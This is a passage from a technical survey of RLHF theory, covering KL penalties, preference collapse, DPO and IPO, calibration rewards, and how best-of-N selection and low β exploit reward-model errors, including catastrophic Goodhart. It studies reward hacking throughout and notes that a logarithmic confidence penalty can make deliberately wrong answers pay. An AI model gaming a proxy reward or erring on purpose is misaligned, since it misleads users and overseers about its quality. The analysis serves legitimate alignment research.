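Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, reach the same family of solutions by maximising entropy while requiring the expected reward to be at least that of the standard optimum and the KL divergence to be no larger. Only the standard optimum meets both conditions as stated, because any model that met them would score at least as high on the standard objective, which has a unique optimum. The method can add variety only because Pan and colleagues choose the coefficients by hand instead of deriving them from the conditions.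 They also propose a version without the KL condition, which does allow higher entropy.

### Preference collapse from the reference model

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it "preference collapse" when a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that with no penalty, a 51/49 split in preferences produces a model that always gives the majority answer. Their main argument, though, is that collapse can happen even at β = 1. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model gives A only 0.1% of the probability the two share. The optimum then gives A only about 0.2%. Lowering β would raise A's share, so this failure is different from the zero-temperature limit.

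Such lopsided references appear to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small language models, the reference model usually put almost all of the pair's probability on one response. They suggest that length is partly responsible, because each token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

Their remedy starts from the desired result, a model whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)), and works backwards to the term that must be added to the reward. If that term is a function R of the response's probability π, the conditions for an optimum lead to the differential equation

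π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0.

Its solution is −log π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the remedy is Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.

This objective produced unreadable text when applied directly. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is per token) reached 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. This is probably because nonsensical strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and without a reference model each nonsensical string keeps some probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and keep a KL-style term for the rest.

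On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this version reduced the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, measured by KL divergence on pairs of responses. The output became less varied by the paper's own measure, entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens.

Matching preferences response by response also makes an opinion's share depend on how many ways it can be phrased. If A can be phrased in two equally good ways and B in only one, the three responses get weights of 7, 7 and 3, and A's share becomes 82%. A reference model that gives each opinion half the probability, and splits A's half between its two phrasings, restores the correct 70% at β = 1. The reference model therefore helps when it is balanced between opinions, even if it is far from uniform over individual texts.

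### More than two answers

With three or more answers, the reward model itself can misrepresent the population's preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises a result that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average success against all the others.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model therefore gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, the trained model chooses B 51% of the time and A 38% at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it chooses B about 95% of the time, and in the limit as β goes to 0 it always chooses B, although 60%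 of people rank A first.

This error arises before β enters the calculation, and no choice of β puts A first. When β is low, a slight misranking makes the majority's favourite disappear completely. Soft Preference Learning has the same problem, because its guarantee for several answers assumes that a single set of rewards can reproduce the population's choices.

### When the model is unsure

The same loss occurs when the uncertainty concerns facts. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between questions in a group where the correct answer is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If it answers A with probability q, its expected accuracy is

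0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This increases all the way to q = 1. Always answering A is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for answering A 70% of the time. But a user who treats the probability of an answer as the model's confidence now sees 100% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a decision model, says that such a reward trains the model's answer but not the probability it assigns to that answer.

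A proper scoring rule has the opposite effect: it gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. In this case its expected value is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²,

which is 0.30 at q = 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.21 at q = 0.7. The logarithmic loss used in pretraining and in fitting reward models is also a proper scoring rule, so both stages encourage accurate probabilities. Maximising accuracy does not.

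Keeping the KL penalty only partly helps. If the reference model is already calibrated at 70%, the accuracy reward raises A's probability to 78% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. If the reference is even, β = 0.47 produces the correct 70%, but questions with a true probability of 90% need β = 0.36, so no single β calibrates both.

Another solution is to have the model state its confidence separately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. It can choose the top answer every time without hiding its uncertainty, although the probability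 of producing that answer still can't serve as a measure of confidence.

The choice of scoring rule matters because the model also chooses the answer being scored. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty can make deliberate mistakes worthwhile. With equal weights, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. Under the Brier version, the first answer averages 0.25 and the deliberately wrong one still scores 0, so the first is the better choice.

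### One user, one question

Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should not reproduce every proportion in the population. For example, it should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and ask a model to match the population's proportions only where no single answer is correct.

Even on a question of taste, someone who asks once may want only the best answer. If nothing else is known about the user, always answering A gives them the answer they prefer 70% of the time, while sampling A and B in a 70/30 ratio does so only 58% of the time. Sampling doesn't serve the minority especially well either, because people who prefer B would still get A 70% of the time.

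The proportions matter when someone uses many outputs together. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers are divided 90/10 or 20/80. A model at zero temperature could also describe this division in every response, but only if the reward ranked a description of the disagreement above a plain recommendation.

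### Comparisons that all go one way

A model can end up at the zero-temperature limit without anyone choosing a low β. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref). For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, define

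h = log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ).

The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where h measures how much training has increased the preferred response's advantage. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the data, this loss has the same optimum as penalised RLHF.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where every recorded comparison favours the same response. Increasing h then always reduces the loss, so no finite h minimises it. The rejected response's probability goes to zero at any β, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts a unanimous choice only if the reward gap is infinite, and the gap is still infinite after dividing by β.

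The comparisons for a pair can be one-sided even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and the dataset has only three comparisons of that pair, all three will favour A about 51% of the time. A pair with a single comparison is always one-sided.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. At every β they tried, DPO converged to always giving the top-ranked answer. They suggest that standard RLHF is less vulnerable because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite.

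The proof applies to training that runs to completion, and the test used a model with only three parameters. In a shorter run, β still has an effect. For the model to predict a comparison with 99% confidence, h must reach 46 at β = 0.1 but only 4.6 at β = 1, so the loss flattens much sooner at the higher β. A language model also shares its weights across prompts, which may stop it from fitting each pair separately.

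Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the unbounded reward with a response's win rate: the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from a fixed comparison model. Since a win rate cannot exceed 1, the penalty continues to have an effect. The resulting loss is

( h − 1/(2β) )²,

so training increases the preferred response's advantage by a set amount and then stops. With two answers, unanimous preferences and even starting probabilities, IPO gives the preferred answer 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases. IPO still approaches 100% as β goes to zero, so it restores control over the temperature without changing the limit.

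IPO also does not reproduce the proportions of a divided population. If people split 70/30 between two answers and the comparison model gives both equal probability, IPO gives the majority answer 55% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.1. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises the use of the same target for every recorded pair because it pushes too hard on close calls and too little on clear ones.

IPO also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that each response can still move far from its reference probability. DPO has the same weakness. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed that, as a result, the preferred response became less likely during training while its lead over the rejected one grew. The lost probability can go to responses that no rater has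 compared.

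## Theory: how a hard maximum magnifies errors in the reward

Suppose a reward model scores responses accurately except for one in 1,000, which it wrongly gives the top score. Best-of-N returns an overrated response whenever at least one of its N draws is overrated. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 1% at N = 10, 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, but a longer search is more likely to find one of its mistakes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so overpays.

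Lowering β has a similar effect. In the A–D example, suppose C's true reward is 0.2 instead of 1.2 and the other three scores are correct. The expected true reward is 0.83 for the reference model, 0.835 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.2 in the limit. Over the same range the expected proxy reward rises from 0.98 to 1.20, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement.

The true reward peaks at about 0.837 near β = 1.5, and below β = 0.7 the model is worse than the reference. For the tilted distribution, the turning point has a simple meaning, because

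d E[true reward] / d(1/β) = Cov(true reward, proxy reward),

where the covariance is over the model's own outputs at that β. At first the covariance is positive, mostly because D scores badly on both measures. As D becomes rare, the remaining variation is mostly between C and the pair A and B, where the proxy ranks the responses the wrong way round.

Best-of-N never improves on the reference model in this example. Its expected true reward is 0.78 at N = 2, 0.62 at N = 4 and 0.26 at N = 16. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates, so C's lead of 0.2 over A has the same effect as a lead of 20 would.

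### How fast the damage can grow

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how much true reward best-of-N can lose. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error ε², averaged over the reference model's responses. Their yardstick is any comparison model π*, and the regret is π*'s expected true reward minus that of best-of-N. The bound also depends on the coverage coefficient

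C(π*) = E[ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ], averaged over responses from π*,

which is large when the reference model rarely produces what π* produces. If π* is the filtered model and the reference model is right a share p of the time, the coefficient is 1/p.

For rewards between 0 and 1, and N at least of the order of C(π*) · log(1/ε²), the regret is at most a constant times

C(π*) · log(1/ε²) / N + √(N · ε²).

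The coverage term, C(π*) · log(1/ε²)/N, reflects the chance that none of the N draws is as good as what π* would produce. More draws reduce it. The error term, √(N · ε²), grows with N because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as probable as it was under the reference model. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[ |error| ] ≤ √( C(π) · ε² )

for any model π, and for best-of-N the coefficient C(π) is at most N.

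Suppose C(π*) is 20 and the typical error ε is 0.01. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both terms are about 0.13 at N = 160. At N = 10,000 the coverage term has fallen to 0.002, but the error term has reached 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret itself can never exceed 1. Huang, Block and colleagues write that the regret becomes arbitrarily large as N grows, but this is true only of the bound.

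They also prove a matching lower bound. For any N above a small constant and any ε up to 1/4, there is a problem with good coverage where best-of-N's regret is at least about √N · ε, up to logarithmic factors. A simple construction shows where the square root comes from. One response in N is worse than the rest by √N · ε, but the reward model scores it very slightly above them. The mean squared error is about ε², and best-of-N returns a bad response about 63% of the time, so it loses about 0.63 · √N · ε on average. The opening example fits this pattern at N = 1,000.

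The proof uses a different problem for each N, so it does not show that regret grows as √N on any one problem. In the opening example with N = 10, an overrated response appears only 1% of the time, while the bound's error term is 0.1.

A well-chosen N balances the two terms and gives a regret of about (C(π*) · ε²)^(1/3), or 0.13 in the numerical example. Huang, Block and colleagues show that no method using the same reward model can guarantee a regret below about √(C(π*) · ε²), which is 0.045 here. Best-of-N cannot guarantee a regret this low even if the developer knows ε and C(π*), although it comes close under a stricter coverage condition.

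### Why the choice of penalty matters

The chi-squared divergence measures distance from the reference model as

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[ ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )² ] = ½ · ( C(π) − 1 ).

The chi-squared divergence is therefore the coverage coefficient C(π), apart from a constant and a factor of one half. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality above, if a model's chi-squared divergence is small, the reward error under that model cannot be much larger than under the reference model. KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio and can stay small while C(π) is huge.

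With a chi-squared penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio π/π_ref grows linearly with the reward, whereas in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty limits the ratio to about 11, while a KL penalty allows up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

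To extend the opening example, suppose 10% of the reference model's responses are good, with true and proxy rewards of 0.5. Another 0.1% are overrated, meaning they are useless but have a proxy reward of 1. The remaining 89.9% are useless and have a proxy reward of 0. The table shows the optimum's share of good and overrated responses under each penalty.

| β | KL: good | KL: overrated | Chi-squared: good | Chi-squared: overrated |
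|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.6% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 62% | 18% | 40% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 94% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.0005 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the KL penalty, at most 63% of responses are good, whatever the value of β. The exponential factor is exp(0.5/β) for a good response and the square of that, exp(1/β), for an overrated one. So when good responses have become 30 times as likely relative to the ordinary useless ones, overrated responses have become 900 times as likely. With the chi-squared penalty, an overrated response gains only about twice as much as a good one at β = 0.05. Best-of-N falls between the two penalties, with 95% good responses at N = 45 and 37% at N = 1,000.

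The last row shows that the chi-squared penalty gives no protection in the zero-temperature limit. The optimum under this penalty reaches that limit while β is still positive, because it can give a response a probability of exactly zero.

Huang, Block and colleagues turn this penalty into a selection method called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N responses, uses their scores to estimate λ, then goes through a set of N responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight in the formula above. Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the regret is at most a constant times

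√( C(π*) · ε² ) + β · C(π*) + ε²/β.

This bound does not depend on N, so drawing more samples cannot push performance below the guaranteed level, though performance that starts above that level can still fall as N grows. The method achieves the best possible guarantee when β is near ε/√C(π*), but a developer would have to estimate ε and C(π*). As β tends to zero, ε²/β grows without limit, so the method protects against a large N but not against a small β.

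The same idea works during training. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use both penalties together by replacing log(π/π_ref) in DPO with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation of DPO requires. They bound the resulting model's regret against any model that the comparison data covers well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data covers every model that training could produce. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and some maximum R, and that the network can represent the optimum. Their bound contains the factor e^(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5, so the bound is more useful for showing how regret scales than for estimating its size.

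### Soft best-of-N and the turning point

Soft best-of-N, which chooses among the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/β), also allows the amount of search and the strength of selection to be set separately. At a very large β, it amounts to a single draw from the reference model. In the A–D example with C overrated, two candidates and β = 0.5 give an expected true reward of 0.843, compared with 0.83 for the reference model and 0.78 for ordinary best-of-2.

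Khalaf and colleagues ask what shape the true reward takes as selection becomes stronger. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference model's responses, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-N then returns a response with density N · u^(N−1), which moves towards the top percentiles as N grows. They state a theorem that expected true reward along such a path either changes in one direction only or has a single turning point, for any bounded true reward. This allows four cases:

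- The true reward rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls from the start.

The theorem is false as stated, so a developer can't always find the best N by increasing it until the true reward drops. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses in percentiles 0–50 and 90–99 of the proxy, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-N then has an expected true reward of 0.59 at N = 1, 0.37 at N = 3, 0.71 at N = 25 and 0.37 at N = 100. The reward falls, rises and falls again, so stopping at the first drop would miss the peak.

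The proof relies on a result that averaging a fixed function over a suitable family of distributions cannot increase its number of sign changes, but Khalaf and colleagues apply this to a function that changes with the strength of selection. A narrower version of the theorem is correct for best-of-N. If the true reward has at most one turning point when plotted against proxy percentile, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. This covers the common worry that a reward model is reliable for ordinary responses and misleading for those it scores highest.

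They also offer a test for which case applies, based on whether the true reward rises or falls at the lowest and highest percentiles. The slope at the top determines the direction for very large N, but the slope at the bottom is a poor guide to the direction for small N. For example, if the true reward climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of percentiles and then falls steadily back to 0, the test predicts an initial improvement, but the expected true reward drops from 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.37 at N = 2.

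Their tuning method, HedgeTune, searches for the setting at which the derivative of expected true reward is zero. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, with the true scores perhaps coming from a more expensive judge. If there are several turning points, the setting it finds may not be the best.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a regret bound for soft best-of-N that shows what β trades off. They convert both the proxy and the true reward to percentiles under the reference model, so only errors in ranking count. They then define a tilted error,

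e_β = β · log E_ref[ exp( (r_true − r_proxy)²/β ) ],

which is close to the mean squared error when β is large and approaches the largest squared error as β → 0. Compared with the best possible model, the regret is at most

√e_β · ( √C_proxy + √C_true ) + √( 2 log( 1 + (C_proxy − 1)/N ) ) + β · log C_true.

Here C_proxy is one divided by the reference probability of the responses with the highest proxy reward, and C_true is the same quantity for the true reward. Lowering β shrinks β · log C_true, the term for the reward lost by not always choosing the best response. But it also moves e_β from an average error towards the worst error on any response, so an intermediate β can give the lowest bound.

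Unlike the bound of Huang, Block and colleagues, this one stays finite as N grows. However, C_proxy is very large when the top-scoring response is a single long text that the reference model almost never writes. The bound can also be too loose to be informative, since regret cannot exceed 1. In the paper's numerical example, the reference model gives an optimal response 5% of the time, the proxy is wrong about 5% of responses, and N is 256. The bound is then about 9.3 for ordinary best-of-N and about 5.2 for soft best-of-N at its best β, near 0.53. A smaller bound does not prove smaller regret, so the case for smoothing also depends on examples and experiments.

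### The penalty as insurance

Another way to understand the KL penalty is as insurance against errors in the reward. Imagine an opponent who sees the trained model and then subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response. The opponent's choice must satisfy

E_ref[ exp(Δ(y)/β) ] ≤ 1.

A standard duality result for KL divergence shows that the model's expected reward after the opponent's most damaging allowed change to the reward is exactly the penalised objective, E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Maximising that objective therefore prepares the model for the worst reward error the opponent is allowed to introduce. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) develops this interpretation for a wider family of divergences.

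The opponent's best choice is Δ(y) = β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), which subtracts the most reward from the responses whose probability increased by the largest factor in training. For the tilted distribution, this choice leaves every response with the same reduced reward, so changing the model's answers cannot increase that reward.

The constraint limits Δ(y) to at most β · log(1/π_ref(y)), so the protection shrinks in proportion to β. For C, with a reference probability of 0.15, it covers an overestimate of at most 1.9 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 0.1 and 0.019 at β = 0.01. Even these amounts assume that the reward model underrates other responses enough to satisfy the constraint on the average.

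For errors outside the budget, the same duality gives a weaker guarantee:

E[true reward] ≥ J(π) − β · log E_ref[ exp( (r_proxy − r_true)/β ) ],

where J(π) is the penalised objective. When the proxy overrates C by 1.0, the guaranteed true reward is 0.77 at β = 1, 0.25 at β = 0.1 and 0.20 at β = 0.01. The actual values are 0.835, 0.54 and 0.20. As β approaches zero, the deduction approaches the largest overestimate for any response that the reference model can produce, however rarely it does so.

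### When errors have heavy tails

The deduction can also be infinite at every β, which leaves no protection against errors in the reward. This happens when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then have a small KL divergence and an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no real improvement. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

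Suppose that under the reference model, the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. Scores above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 (10⁻⁵ × 10⁶) to the expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. A higher threshold gives the same gain with an even smaller divergence. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, raising the probability of scores above a million to 10⁻⁵ would require a divergence of about 10.

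If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.00015 changes its average by less than 0.01. The model in this example is therefore about as good as the reference model on average, and its huge gain in proxy reward has brought no benefit. A small divergence limits the average damage to a bounded true reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher proxy reward reflects a higher true reward.

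Increasing β does not help, because the penalised objective has no maximum at any β when the proxy is heavy-tailed. The constant Z in the tilted distribution is also infinite. The theorem proves that bad models with very high scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training, which could still bring real improvement.

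Hard selection can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V among the selected responses returns to its level before selection as the threshold rises, because extreme proxy rewards are then almost always due to extreme errors.

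Their results for light-tailed errors are the opposite. The factor exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so if X and V are independent, tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by the true reward would. If V also has no upper bound, its average grows without bound as β → 0. Under these assumptions, the model does best in the zero-temperature limit. The argument holds only if exp(X/β) has a finite average at every β, which is true for normally distributed errors but fails for exponentially distributed ones when β is small.

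A reward with a fixed maximum cannot have a heavy tail, so 0/1 verifiable rewards avoid catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form. But capping a reward can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were capped. Their measurements on two open reward models mostly suggest light tails.

Independence is the harder assumption to defend, because reward models may be much less reliable for some kinds of response than others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model adds normal noise with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all very high scores belong to mediocre responses with large positive noise. Kwa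 and colleagues say that the average V of responses scoring above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because selection still favours the best of the noisily scored responses, but the average no longer grows without limit.

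## Theory: when choosing the top response loses nothing

If the reward is correct and covers everything the developer cares about, no model scores higher than one that always gives the top response. Ordinary sequential decision problems also have a deterministic optimal policy, provided the decision-maker can see the current situation. The penalised objective favours a random model only because its KL term depends on the probabilities themselves.

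### The case for a model without randomness

Korbak and colleagues also published their collapse argument as an essay on an online forum, where several commenters rejected its premise. One wrote that developers should often aim for a zero-entropy policy, because the best action is not random and the model should give the output that looks best given its beliefs. Another wrote that the harm of collapsing onto a bad output is no argument against collapsing onto the best one.

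Repeated sampling looks like an exception. Suppose again that 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, and that a user receives two answers from separate calls that cannot see each other. If each call gives A with probability q, the chance that neither answer suits the user is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

This is the expected Brier score from the earlier example, so it is smallest at q = 0.7, where at least one answer suits the user 79% of the time. Always answering A succeeds only 70% of the time. But a model that can see its first answer can give A and then B, which always succeeds and needs no randomness. The commenter who favoured zero entropy proposed rewarding this directly, by scoring each attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the earlier ones failed. A near-copy of a failed answer would then score poorly, so the reward encourages variety. The commenter thought staying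 close to web text was a roundabout way to get ten different answers.

Defenders of the penalty replied that web text may already roughly reflect human values, in which case a reward model needs to be accurate only on similar text. One added that staying close to existing data is an important protection if people never learn to give good feedback on hard tasks. The advocate of zero entropy also saw a use for the penalty during training, to keep the model exploring and to stop it from changing faster than the reward model can adapt.

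Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual algorithm for RLHF, limits how much each update changes the model. The commenter also argued that a well-tuned PPO run can therefore do without the KL penalty, at least while training changes the model only a little. The reply was that such limits, like stopping early, are implicit KL penalties. They are weaker, though, because PPO measures each update from the model just before it, and many small updates can add up to a large change from the reference model.

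Early RLHF work controlled the total distance from the reference model more directly. Lambert describes how a feedback controller originally set β, raising it when the KL divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell short. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same distance. A small fixed β does not ensure this, and with no penalty the distance depends on the run's length and step size.

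### How much data it takes to find the best response

All of this assumes that someone knows which response is best. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, asks how many comparisons a reward model needs to find it. Kang's measure, temperature-zero regret, is

E[ r(y*) − r(ŷ) ],

where r is the true reward, y* is the best response to a prompt, ŷ is the response that the learned reward ranks first, and the average runs over prompts. Earlier papers used KL-regularised regret, the shortfall in the penalised objective. It equals β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β), where π̂ is the tilted distribution for the learned reward and π_β the one for the true reward.

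In the original A–D example, suppose the learned reward for C is 1.3 instead of its true 1.2. C still ranks first, so temperature-zero regret is zero, while KL-regularised regret at β = 0.1 is about 0.01. If the learned reward for C is 0.99 instead, A or B ranks first. Temperature-zero regret then rises to 0.2, while KL-regularised regret rises only to 0.04.

The table compares Kang's guarantees with the earlier ones. "Online" means the developer refits the reward after each new comparison and uses it to generate the next pair of responses. "Offline" means the developer uses a fixed set of comparisons between responses from the reference model.

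| | KL-regularised regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|
| Total over T online rounds | order log T | below a constant |
| After n offline comparisons | order 1/n | order e^(−cn) |
| Offline comparisons for regret ε | order 1/ε | order log(1/ε) |

Cutting regret tenfold takes ten times as much data under the 1/ε guarantee, but a fixed number of extra comparisons under the logarithmic one.

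Kang assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward belongs to the class the learner can fit. The class must also be compact, which roughly means that it contains its limits and that a finite list of its members can approximate all of them to any chosen accuracy. Every reward in the class must have a single best response to each prompt, ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin Δ.

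The proof first uses the margin Δ to show that a learned reward within Δ/2 of the true reward for every response must rank the same response first. By compactness, there are then only finitely many ways of choosing top responses, so regret is either zero or at least some fixed amount. Any reward with nonzero regret also predicts raters' choices worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed gap γ in average log-loss. The probability that such a reward still fits n comparisons best falls exponentially with n, and the sum of these probabilities over all online rounds is finite. The result is probabilistic, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), which uses the same measure, notes that no sample size guarantees zero regret for every possible dataset.

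Kang's bound for pairwise comparisons can shrink very slowly as comparisons are added. Its constant is c = γ² / (128(log 2 + 2B)²), where B is the largest absolute reward. With B = 1 and γ = 0.01, each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about 21 million additional comparisons.

Kang's simulation did far better than that. It used six responses and a test problem chosen so that the best response to every prompt won by a margin of at least 0.27. In the online runs, with β at 1, 1/2 and 1/3, regret fell to almost zero well before the hundredth comparison. In the offline runs, regret fell tenfold about every 480 comparisons, and an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a log scale).

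### Ties and small margins

An exact tie for first place violates Kang's conditions, but choosing either response loses nothing because both are best. Near-ties are a bigger problem because the better response is hard to identify. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, the majority among 1,000 comparisons favours B less than 0.1% of the time. If 50.5% prefer A, the majority favours B about 38% of the time, and reducing that to the error rate in the first case takes about 100,000 comparisons.

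Each mistake in the closer case adds 0.02 to the regret instead of 0.2, but that does not make up for the extra mistakes. If the margin can take any value, the worst one for n comparisons is about 1.5/√n, which gives an expected regret of about 0.34/√n. Guaranteeing an expected regret of ε then takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Without a lower bound on the margin, therefore, finding the best response has a worse guarantee than recovering the penalised policy at a fixed β.

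The condition is also strict because it applies to every reward in the class. The weights of a neural reward model can change gradually from a setting that ranks A first to one that ranks B first, and somewhere along the way A must tie with another response. If the class contains all weights up to some size, then either the condition fails or every reward in the class ranks the same response first, which leaves nothing to learn. Kang acknowledges that the class used in the simulation breaks the condition, since it includes a reward that scores every response zero.

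This gap can be closed when there are finitely many prompts and responses, because then only the true reward needs to have the margin. A fitted reward that picks a wrong response must be off by at least Δ/2 for some prompt and response, and the probability of an error of that fixed size falls exponentially with more data.

For long texts, even the true reward may have no useful margin, because changing a comma produces another response of almost the same quality. Kang treats the margin as a difference that users would notice. This is reasonable if near-copies count as one response, since confusing them barely changes the quality.

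### Collecting comparisons at a positive temperature

Kang applies the zero-temperature rule only when scoring the learned reward. To collect comparisons online, the procedure samples both responses from the tilted distribution at a fixed, positive β. At zero temperature, both samples would be the same response, so comparing them would provide no information and an early mistake could become permanent.

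The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls. Tilting can reduce a response's probability to as little as e^(−2B/β) times its reference value. For pairs, the proof multiplies γ by the square of that factor. With B = 1, this square is 0.018 at β = 1 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at β = 0.1.

The bounded total also leaves out the responses that raters see along the way. In the A–D example at β = 0.1, those responses average a reward of 1.12, compared with 1.20 for C. This 0.08 shortfall recurs every round, however well the reward model has learned which response is best.

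### Taking the best of a limited sample

Temperature-zero regret also assumes that one can find the top-ranked response among everything the reference model could write. Best-of-N searches only N draws, which limits both how highly ranked a response it can find and how far it can drift from the reference model.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* finds that best-of-N gives a good tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence for N below 1,000. At N = 999, it can beat a reference sample up to 99.9% of the time, with a KL divergence below 6. The usual formula for the divergence, log N − (N−1)/N, can greatly overstate it. If the reference model splits its probability equally between one good answer and one bad answer, the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable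 that N draws almost never contain a repeat.

In that case, and with no ties, best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a divergence of 0.64. The smallest possible divergence for an 80% win rate is 0.62, so the hard maximum uses little more than necessary. However, these win rates are computed with the same reward that selects the response, so they cannot reveal errors in that reward.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead use the true reward to measure the win rate, which is the probability that a response from the model beats one from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's quality by its pairwise error ε_pw, which is how often it orders two responses from the reference model differently from the true reward. If only one of the two rewards gives a tie, that counts as half an error.

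For any comparison model π*, they prove that the win rate of best-of-N falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

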